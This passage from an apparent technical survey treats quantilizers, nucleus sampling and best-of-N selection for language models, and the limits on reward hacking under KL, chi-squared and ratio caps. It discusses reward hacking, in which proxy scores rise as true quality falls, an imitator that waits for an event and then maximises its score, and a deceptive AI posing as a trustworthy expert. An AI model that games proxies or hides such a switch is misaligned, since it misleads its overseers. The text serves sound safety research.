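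Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the rate of any outcome, such as a correct or a harmful answer, can't differ between two sampling rules by more than the chance that their texts diverge. This limit is useful only when the rules are almost identical. For their method to guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points over 1,024 tokens, the probability masses that the two rules retain would have to agree to within about 0.01% per step on average. If one of the rules is plain sampling, the other could remove only about 0.01% of the probability at each step.

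In eight comparisons on the same model and problems, the accuracy gap was at most 2.4% of the proven limit. Mathematics is a forgiving test because many different wordings lead to the same number. The results are weak evidence about the rate of harmful answers, which could depend on a single early choice.

### Likelihood is not harmlessness

Unlike a quantilizer's proxy score, a token's likelihood isn't meant to measure what people want, so a harmful token can rank first.

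Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with one of two tokens. One starts a refusal and has a probability of 0.04, and the other starts a compliant answer and has a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, the compliant token fills the nucleus by itself, so nucleus sampling removes the refusal. Out of 1,000 such requests, the model would refuse about 40 under plain sampling and none under nucleus sampling. If the probabilities are swapped, it would comply with about 40 under plain sampling and none under nucleus sampling. If neither token's probability reaches 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps both tokens and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

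Nucleus sampling therefore turns a strong tendency into a certainty, whether the tendency is safe or unsafe. In both cases the leading token becomes only 1.04 times as likely, which is within the limit on the probability ratio. But the limit applies only to increases, so it doesn't prevent nucleus sampling from removing a refusal, a benefit that the ranking doesn't count, like the omitted benefits in Carey's analysis. *Q-resafe (2025)*, a study of safety in compressed language models, reports that changing decoding settings can significantly alter how susceptible a safety-trained model is to harmful prompts.

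The ranking also depends on how many ways there are to word a reply. Suppose a compliant answer always starts with the same token, which has a probability of 0.55, while refusals are spread over nine opening tokens with a probability of 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the compliant token and eight of the nine refusal tokens, so the probability of a refusal falls to 0.42. With p = 0.5 it keeps only the compliant token, and the model never refuses.

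Truncating later tokens adds little protection, because once a harmful passage has begun, every token in it can be likely. Knowing that every token is in the support of human writing wouldn't help either, since people write harmful text too. Suppose the first token begins a harmful answer with probability 0.1 and a harmless one with probability 0.9, and each of the next 100 tokens in the harmful answer has probability 0.99. Plain sampling produces that exact harmful text with probability 0.037. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps both openings but removes every alternative to the later harmful tokens, so the text's probability rises to 0.1.

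Whether truncation makes the model more harmful depends on the alternatives it removed. If they were only other ways to phrase the same answer, the chance of harm is 10% with or without truncation. If each of them led back to a safe answer, plain sampling would have caused harm 3.7% of the time, so truncation made harm 2.7 times as likely.

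## How can a language model be quantilized, and how does best-of-N compare?

Quantilizing a language model means ranking whole answers by a proxy score and sampling from the top fraction q. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so a program draws a first batch of answers to estimate the cutoff score for that fraction. It then draws fresh answers until one reaches the cutoff, and returns it.

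### Sampling until an answer passes

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call the second step rewind-and-repeat. They show that if a single answer from the model has probability w of reaching the threshold, the procedure makes every passing answer 1/w times as likely as before and never returns any other, so it is a quantilizer with q = w. It needs 1/w draws on average, which is ten for q = 0.1 and a million for q = 0.000001. At q = 0.1, about one request in eight needs more than 20 draws.

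The threshold is an estimate, and errors in it change the guarantee. Suppose a program draws 1,000 test answers and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, aiming for q = 0.01. The true fraction above that score will usually lie between 0.005 and 0.017, so the largest probability ratio could be 200 instead of the intended 100. The program also has to repeat the estimate for each prompt, because the distribution of scores can differ between prompts.

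A variant avoids the estimate. The program draws n answers and returns one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each draw produces a given answer y with its base probability D(y), and even if that draw is among the top k, the program returns it with probability only 1/k. Over n draws, the chance of returning y is therefore at most

n × D(y)/k.

Sampling 100 answers from the model and picking one of the top ten at random makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it is under the model, which is the same limit as for a 0.1-quantilizer. The picked answer beats 94.6% of the model's answers on average, compared with 95% for the exact quantilizer.

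A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that quantilizing can take less computation when the model was trained on records that include scores, such as games of Breakout. The model can continue a record whose stated score is in the top 5%, so only one sample is needed. The guarantee then depends on how well the model has learned what high-scoring records look like, and Carey's experiments showed that this approximation can be rough.

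### How much selection the samples buy

Keeping the top fraction q of answers gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection. One bit takes two draws on average, 10 bits take about a thousand, and 20 bits take about a million. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing probably cannot compete with using the same computation to train a larger model for longer. One reply suggests doing the repeated sampling only once, then training a second model on the answers that were kept.

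There is also a bit-counting argument that quantilizers add nothing new. In it, a powerful maximiser can send only a ten-bit number, which selects one of the first 1,024 plans on a fixed list drawn at random from the base distribution. The best of those plans will typically rank in about the top thousandth, so the maximiser does roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024.

If the base distribution consists of randomly generated programs, any plan that a ten-bit program can describe has a base probability within a constant factor of 1/1,024. A quantilizer that samples from about the top 1/1,024 of that distribution does at least as well as the best such plan. On this view, quantilizing is no safer than the older idea of restricting a powerful system to short messages.

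The equivalence concerns proxy scores and doesn't account for where the options come from. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A system that uses two bits to choose among four human attempts succeeds 15 times in 16, and every attempt is something a person did. If the base were random motor signals, the same two bits would choose among four random movements, all unlikely to make coffee. The second half of the argument fails when the base consists of human plans, because it may then give almost no probability to a short program unlike anything a person would come up with.

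Another drawback of a fixed list is that if its highest-scoring plan is harmful, the maximiser picks that plan every time. Best-of-N avoids this problem by drawing a new list for each decision.

### The cap on best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This is the same as picking from the top k answers with k = 1, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. Taylor's bound on hidden costs therefore holds with N in place of 1/q.

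Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities. If no two answers share a score, best-of-N returns answer y with probability

F(y)ᴺ − G(y)ᴺ,

where F(y) is the chance that one answer from the model scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The first term is the chance that none of the N answers beats y, and the second is the chance that all of them fall short of it. For the three replies about a business plan, the results are:

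| N | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | Mean proxy score | Mean true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 8.3 | 3.4 |

With N = 10, best-of-N is 6.5 times as likely as the base distribution to return the flattering answer. A 0.1-quantilizer would return it every time, which is ten times as likely as under the base distribution and the largest increase it can produce.

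The two rules are easier to compare when scores are continuous and ties never occur. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that it beats. Ranks under plain sampling are spread evenly. All N answers have ranks below u with probability uᴺ, so the density of the winner's rank is

N × uᴺ⁻¹.

Plain sampling has a density of 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the probability ratio at rank u. It reaches its maximum, N, only at the top rank.

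The answer that best-of-N selects has an average rank of N/(N + 1), where an answer's rank is the fraction of plain samples that score below it. If we draw N + 1 answers and give N of them to best-of-N, each is equally likely to score highest, so the remaining answer beats the selected one with probability 1/(N + 1). Best-of-10 therefore has an average rank of 0.909, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, the midpoint of the top tenth. Best-of-10 averages less because all ten of its draws fall below the top tenth 35% of the time.

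### The KL divergence of best-of-N

The density also gives the KL divergence. It is the average of ln(N × uᴺ⁻¹) over the winner's rank, which equals

ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u).

Integrating by parts gives an average of ln u of −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 10, the divergence of best-of-N is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. A quantilizer multiplies the base model's probability by the same factor, 1/q, for every output it can return, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.30 for q = 0.1.

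The table also includes a quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10, and the rule that achieves the highest average rank at that divergence. This rule weights each answer by an exponential of its rank.

| Rule | Average rank | Largest ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.246-quantilizer | 0.877 | 4.1 | 1.40 |
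| Exponential weighting | 0.910 | 11.1 | 1.40 |

With the largest ratio fixed at ten, the quantilizer ranks higher than best-of-10, as follows from Taylor's optimality theorem. With the KL divergence fixed at 1.40, best-of-10 ranks higher than the quantilizer and almost as high as any rule can. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in their examples. They add that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. The first two rows show the same result, since both rules use ten draws on average.

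Many papers had treated the formula for best-of-N as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.40 at N = 10 and keeps growing with N. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and each answer has its own score. It is also close when every answer is so rare that the N draws are unlikely to repeat one. This is usually true of essays but not of replies to "What is the capital of France?", one of the prompts on which Beirami and colleagues found the formula too high.

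A program can also apply best-of-N to successive blocks of an answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and divergence with a tenth as many samples. However, the caps for each block multiply. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of five blocks generates only as much text as four whole answers, but it can make an answer up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely as under the original model.

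### Three limits on drifting from the base

Developers who train a model against a proxy score usually limit the KL divergence from a starting model instead of the largest ratio. A third choice is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average probability ratio minus one, with the average taken over the selecting rule's own outcomes:

χ² = Σ rule(x) × ( rule(x)/base(x) − 1 ).

The chi-squared divergence from the base distribution is 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer and (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for best-of-N with continuous scores. It is therefore 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 4.3 for best-of-10.

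The limits differ most on rare events. Suppose a disastrous answer has a base probability of one in a billion, and a rule raises it to one in a hundred while scaling everything else down evenly. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15,

about a ninth of the divergence of best-of-10. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The next table sets each limit at the value that a 0.1-quantilizer reaches and gives the highest probability that the limit would allow for the disaster.

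| Limit | Value | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Chi-squared | 9 | 1 in 10,500 |
| KL | 2.30 | 1 in 8 |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why the KL penalty is so weak. The KL penalty on an outcome grows with the logarithm of the ratio, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. If a ratio increases tenfold, the KL penalty on that outcome rises by 2.3 and the chi-squared penalty rises about tenfold.

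They also prove that a chi-squared limit protects true worth. Suppose the proxy and the true worth have a correlation of r under the base distribution, and measure gains over the base average in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r.

The part of the proxy that true worth does not explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Selection can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so any proxy gain beyond the largest possible shift in this unexplained part must come from true worth. If scores are spread evenly, best-of-10 gains 1.42 standard deviations on the proxy. With r = 0.9, true worth rises by at least 0.57 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the bound is negative, so true worth could fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same average ratio, without subtracting one,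 to measure how well a base model covers good answers.

All three limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which depend on a number α. The divergence is KL at α = 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. The essay *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty on one of these divergences. The best policy weights actions by an exponential of their score if the penalty is on KL, and is a quantilizer if the penalty is on the largest ratio.

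The essay also gives a case in which the strict limit is a drawback. A person and an AI system can both solve a Sudoku, but the system cannot follow the person's method. Its imitation of the person therefore almost never produces a correct grid, and neither does a quantilizer built on that imitation. A finite α relaxes the limit and lets the system solve the puzzle, but it also removes the assurance that the limit provided, so nothing ensures that the system solves the puzzle in a human way.

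### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

A policy can make rare answers much more likely while keeping KL divergence small, which matters if those answers can have enormous proxy scores. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves at least that score while staying within the limit.

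In the proof, a little probability moves to answers that score above a very high threshold. For example, suppose an answer's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so the average score is 1.5.

| Threshold | Base chance | New chance | KL divergence | New average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

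The second policy reaches the same average score with 1/500 of the divergence, and a higher threshold would reduce the divergence further. If the extreme scores are all errors, the policy's outputs are actually no better than the base model's. The other two limits prevent this by bounding the average score. With the same distribution, it cannot exceed 4.1 if chi-squared is at most 9, or 3.2 if no ratio exceeds 10. The chi-squared limit works because these scores have a finite variance, while a cap on the ratio needs only a finite average.

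If scores are light-tailed, a KL limit bounds the average score. For bell-shaped scores, Mroueh shows that the average rises by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For best-of-10, this bound is 1.67 and the actual gain is 1.54.

Limiting the ratio does not guarantee good answers, however. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that accepts any answer above a threshold, which is a quantilizer. They assumed that the error is independent of true worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true worth of the accepted answers falls back to the base average. A very high total almost always comes from one extreme component, and here that component is the error. Suppose true worth follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³:

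| Threshold | Fraction accepted | Mean true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

Taylor's bound holds in every row, since the answers never become worse than the base average. But after the first row, the program makes more draws with less benefit.

If true worth has no upper limit, and the error is independent of true worth and has a light enough tail, true worth instead keeps rising with the threshold. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only middling answers have errors, which are bell-shaped and average zero. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, and the benefit again disappears.

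It is uncertain how often real proxies have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would score misleadingly high on the larger model. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average. Returning it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points and required 13 nats of KL (nats are the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they expect that errors in future reward models may have heavier tails.

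### When the base only imitates a trusted source

Each of these limits measures drift from the base model, which may itself differ from the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which people never take some action, but the model that imitates them gives it a small probability. A policy identical to the model then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. A quantilizer built on the model has the same problem, since it may take any action the model allows.

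The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Any explanation of how people behave can be modified by adding the clause "until event E happens, then maximise the score". As long as E has never happened, the old and new explanations fit the records equally well, however much evidence there is. If the clause takes 100 extra bits to write, the new explanation keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the old one's weight.

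An agent can therefore wait for E and then maximize while keeping its total KL divergence over its whole lifetime to at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats. More records of human behavior barely help, because they only rule out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on the imitator's weight on the switch. If that weight were really as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a quantilizer over whole policies would be much safer, because a modest q would leave the weight negligible.

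Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a chat and scored it by how positive the student's replies sounded. The original model played the student and also served as the base. Each agent had a fixed KL budget for a 256-token conversation. An empty reply from the student scores a neutral 0.5, so agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more. Agents with 10 nats did this some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

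Lengthening the conversation without raising the divergence budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has a q of 1 in 22,000, and one with 20 nats has a q of 1 in 485 million, so training reached a degree of selection that would take a very large number of samples to match. The experiment does not confirm the full theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising the score.

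Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.39 | 0.498 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model is among those considered, the imitator gives no action more probability than people would. A limit on KL from the imitator therefore also limits KL from the people. The same reasoning would restore a quantilizer's guarantee, because 1/q times the imitator's probability is at most 1/q times the people's. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that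 a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to rely on that where catastrophe is possible.

### Is a language model a safe base?

Jermyn considers the most obvious base distribution, a model trained on human text and given a prompt such as "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" some task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person, so it is unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. It may also come from someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

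Asking for an "extremely capable" person helps with the chemistry but adds risk, because the model might write as a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. Quantilizing further increases both the capability and the risk. With many samples, the program may find text from the same biologist at their best, or from one more capable than anyone alive. It may also find text from a deceptive AI system pretending to be a good biologist. These dangers are why Jermyn thinks a quantilizer gains power only by becoming more dangerous.

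One reply accepts the conclusion but objects to the comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expects the safety lost through filtering to matter less than the chance that the training distribution was never safe. Taylor's bound supports this view. Selection at q = 0.1 multiplies a tiny risk by at most ten, while a base that causes disaster once in a thousand answers is unacceptable even before selection.

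Another commenter says the guarantee fails if hidden costs have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that any useful limit exists. Taylor's bound requires only an acceptable average cost under the base distribution, but nobody can measure that average from samples if it depends on disasters too rare to appear in the samples.

Another proposal is to improve the base distribution gradually by adding the model's own high-scoring answers to its training data. The answers it gives as a fairly good biologist then improve over time, so nobody has to ask for an extraordinary one. Jermyn finds this only slightly reassuring, because a smooth path could lead from an average person to a dangerous system. The increases in probability also multiply across rounds. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an answer up to ten times as likely, so if each round trains the model to reproduce the quantilizer's output, six rounds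 can make an answer a million times as likely as it was under the original model.

Developers train most chatbots to raise a proxy score before release. Quantilizing a chatbot, or applying best-of-N to it, therefore limits how far its outputs drift from those of the released chatbot, not from the human text it first learned from. If the proxy-score training made a harmful kind of answer a thousand times as common, best-of-10 could make it ten thousand times as common as it was before that training.

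## What happens when answers are selected by an imperfect score?

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score while true quality falls. Best-of-N makes it easy to study, because changing N changes only the strength of selection. Experiments with language models have repeatedly found that as N grows, the selected answers first improve and then get worse, while their proxy scores keep rising.

### The 2022 scaling study

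Measuring this pattern with human raters is expensive because every value of N needs many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to select answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

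For best-of-N, the true score followed a simple curve:

true gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

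With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.90 at N = 10 and 1.18 at N = 100. It peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by N = 60,000. The gain changes this slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with. Its quality still peaked at almost the same divergence.

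Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in answer quality to unusual answers, to which the proxy's training no longer applies. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving them higher scores even when extra length no longer helps. Independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxy would not explain the decline, because more selection would never make answers worse if that noise were the only error.

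In the same experiments, training the language model against the proxy by reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

The experiment could detect only disagreements between the two reward models. It would miss any error that both share, and any gap between what raters mark as better and what people want.

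### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true worth of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They proved that

gain in true worth ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

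Here σ is the standard deviation of true worth, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The K part is the limit Mroueh derived for bell-shaped scores. The other part comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so selection can't do better than finding the best of those 2pM.

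A divergence much above ln(pM) therefore brings no further gain and risks reward hacking. The divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, so the best N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give a value for N, because nobody knows p.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then found the best N for each proxy, using up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain was nearly linear in √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data.

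For the smallest proxy, a linear function of ln M fitted almost equally well, but the two larger proxies favoured the square root. The fit supports the formula more than the reasoning behind it, because the theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about other answers. The proxies must have generalised, since every test prompt was new.

### Coverage sets a limit for every rule

Huang and colleagues asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect proxy. In their setting, a program can draw answers from a base model and look up each answer's proxy score and base probability. The program's *regret* is how far the average true worth of its answers falls below that of a target policy, some better way of answering the same prompt. Two quantities determine how small the regret can be.

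One is the proxy's mean squared error under the base model, ε². The other is the *coverage coefficient*, the average probability ratio between the target policy and the base model:

C = Σ target(y) × target(y)/base(y).

C is low if the base model often produces the answers that the target policy favours. For example, C is 4 if the base model is right a quarter of the time and the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model.

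Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection rule and any C of at least 16 that the base model permits, there are cases in which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.1, on a scale where the best answer might be worth 1. More computation does not help, because it adds no information about the answers' true worth. A proxy can be badly wrong about a small group of answers and still have a low average error. If its scores are off by 0.4 on one sixteenth of the base distribution and correct elsewhere, its mean squared error is 0.16/16, or 0.01.

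The same quantities bound the harm from selection. Under any rule, the proxy's average error is at most ε times the square root of the rule's coverage coefficient. For a quantilizer, that coefficient is 1/q, so the average error is at most ε/√q. Taylor's bound for hidden costs grows faster as q shrinks, in proportion to 1/q, because it allows an enormous error on a very rare answer, which a small mean squared error rules out.

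### Why best-of-N needs tuning

For best-of-N, the coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the possible error grows with the square root of N. Huang and colleagues showed that with true worth between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most about

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε × √N.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the target policy's. The second term is the loss from reward hacking, and it grows without limit as N grows. At the best N, regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the lower limit for all rules shrinks in proportion to ε. A proxy with a thousandth of the error would cut the regret of best-of-N to about a hundredth, while a better rule might cut it to a thousandth. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-N does this badly at every N.

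Best-of-N does much better under a stronger condition, which limits the largest probability ratio between the target policy and the base model instead of the average one. If no ratio exceeds C∞, setting N to about C∞ × ln(1/ε) brings the regret close to the lower limit. A quantilizer that ranked answers by true worth would meet this condition with C∞ = 1/q, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N can compete with this ideal quantilizer, even though it uses the flawed proxy.

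The two conditions can differ greatly because one depends on the largest ratio and the other on the average. Suppose the target policy gives one answer a probability of 0.001 and the base model gives it a probability of one in a million. The largest ratio is then at least 1,000, but this answer adds only 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the average. The right N also depends on the prompt, and nobody knows C or ε for a new prompt.

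### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, the number of samples controls both how many options the program has and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to separate the two. A setting β controls the strength of selection, and N only has to be large enough. The rule aims for the distribution that maximises

(mean proxy score) − β × (half the chi-squared divergence from the base model).

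The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight

w(y) = max( 0, (score(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer below the cutoff has no chance, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score. The program works as follows:

1. It draws N answers and scores them.
2. It finds the λ for which the average weight of these answers is 1.
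3. It computes the largest weight any answer could have, W = (highest possible score − λ)/β.
4. It draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with probability w(y)/W.
5. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it rejects N in a row, it returns one more draw without testing it.

For the three replies about a business plan, which have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy scores of 5, 7 and 9, β = 2 gives λ = 4. If 9 is the highest possible score, W is 2.5:

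| Answer | Weight | Chance of acceptance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Detailed | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Flattering | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The largest weight limits how much more likely an answer can become, as a quantilizer's cap of 1/q does. With β = 2, no answer becomes more than 2.5 times as likely, which is also the cap for a 0.4-quantilizer. InferenceTimePessimism has a mean proxy score of 6.9, compared with 7.5 for the quantilizer, which achieves the highest mean score possible for a given cap. InferenceTimePessimism instead achieves the highest mean score possible for a given chi-squared divergence, so it spreads its choices more widely.

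Its regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C reduces this to a multiple of √(C × ε²), which matches the lower limit for all rules. N does not appear in the bound, so once N is large enough, drawing more answers can't weaken the guarantee. Actual performance may still decline if it starts out better than the guarantee.

The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. Imitating the best rule for a KL penalty in the same way could take exponentially many samples in 1/β, because that rule can make some answers vastly more likely. Choosing β is difficult in practice because the ideal value again depends on the unknown C and ε.

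Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N with N = 8,192 second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
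| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made GSM8K answers worse than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this. That is the only difference in the table that clearly exceeds the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks. The comparison also favours the new method, because its results are for the best β, while N was fixed at a large value.

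Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because answers to these questions are either right or wrong. In that case, the ideal policy gives every correct answer the same probability ratio, so the largest ratio equals the average. Best-of-N is then close to optimal with a well-tuned N.

### Average worth or win rate?

Adam Block, who helped write that analysis, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It argues that average true worth is often the wrong goal. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and best-of-N uses only the ranking. Doubling every proxy score leaves its choices unchanged but can greatly increase the proxy's mean squared error.

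They therefore measure the *win rate*, the chance that a selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting half. The proxy's error, e, is how often it misranks two random answers. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best any rule can do. The cases where best-of-N did badly involve rare answers whose worth the proxy misjudges by a large amount, and these barely affect the win rate.

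Reward hacking remains possible if N is too large. To prevent it, Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximises the proxy score minus a penalty for giving any answer more than M times its probability under the base model. They prove that the solution is to draw from the base model's answers in the top 1/M by proxy score. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they do not cite Taylor's paper. In practice, the program draws N answers and returns one at random from the best N/M.

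Apart from constant factors, the shortfall in win rate compared with a target policy is at most

M × e + (target probability above M times the base) + 1/N.

The first term is Taylor's bound in another form, with a misjudged comparison as the hidden cost. The middle term comes from the probability that the cap cuts off. If the target policy gives a group of answers a probability of 0.3 and the base model gives it 0.01, a cap of 10 allows at most 0.1, which leaves an excess of 0.2. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows, so drawing more samples is safe once M is fixed.

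Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, whatever its setting, falls much further short in win rate than the quantilizer. They report no experiments, and they expect most developers to keep using best-of-N because M needs tuning too.

Win rate is a poor measure of safety because it ignores how bad an answer is. Slightly clumsy advice and disastrous advice each count as one lost comparison. The theorem that best-of-N is nearly optimal therefore does not limit rare, serious harm. Taylor's bound still limits such harm for the quantilizer, with a factor of M that does not grow with N.

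### Finding the point where hacking sets in

Someone who can check the true worth of some answers can directly estimate the selection strength at which true worth peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, true worth falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. The paper's HedgeTune algorithm estimates the threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

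HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1. For best-of-N, it then finds the N at which

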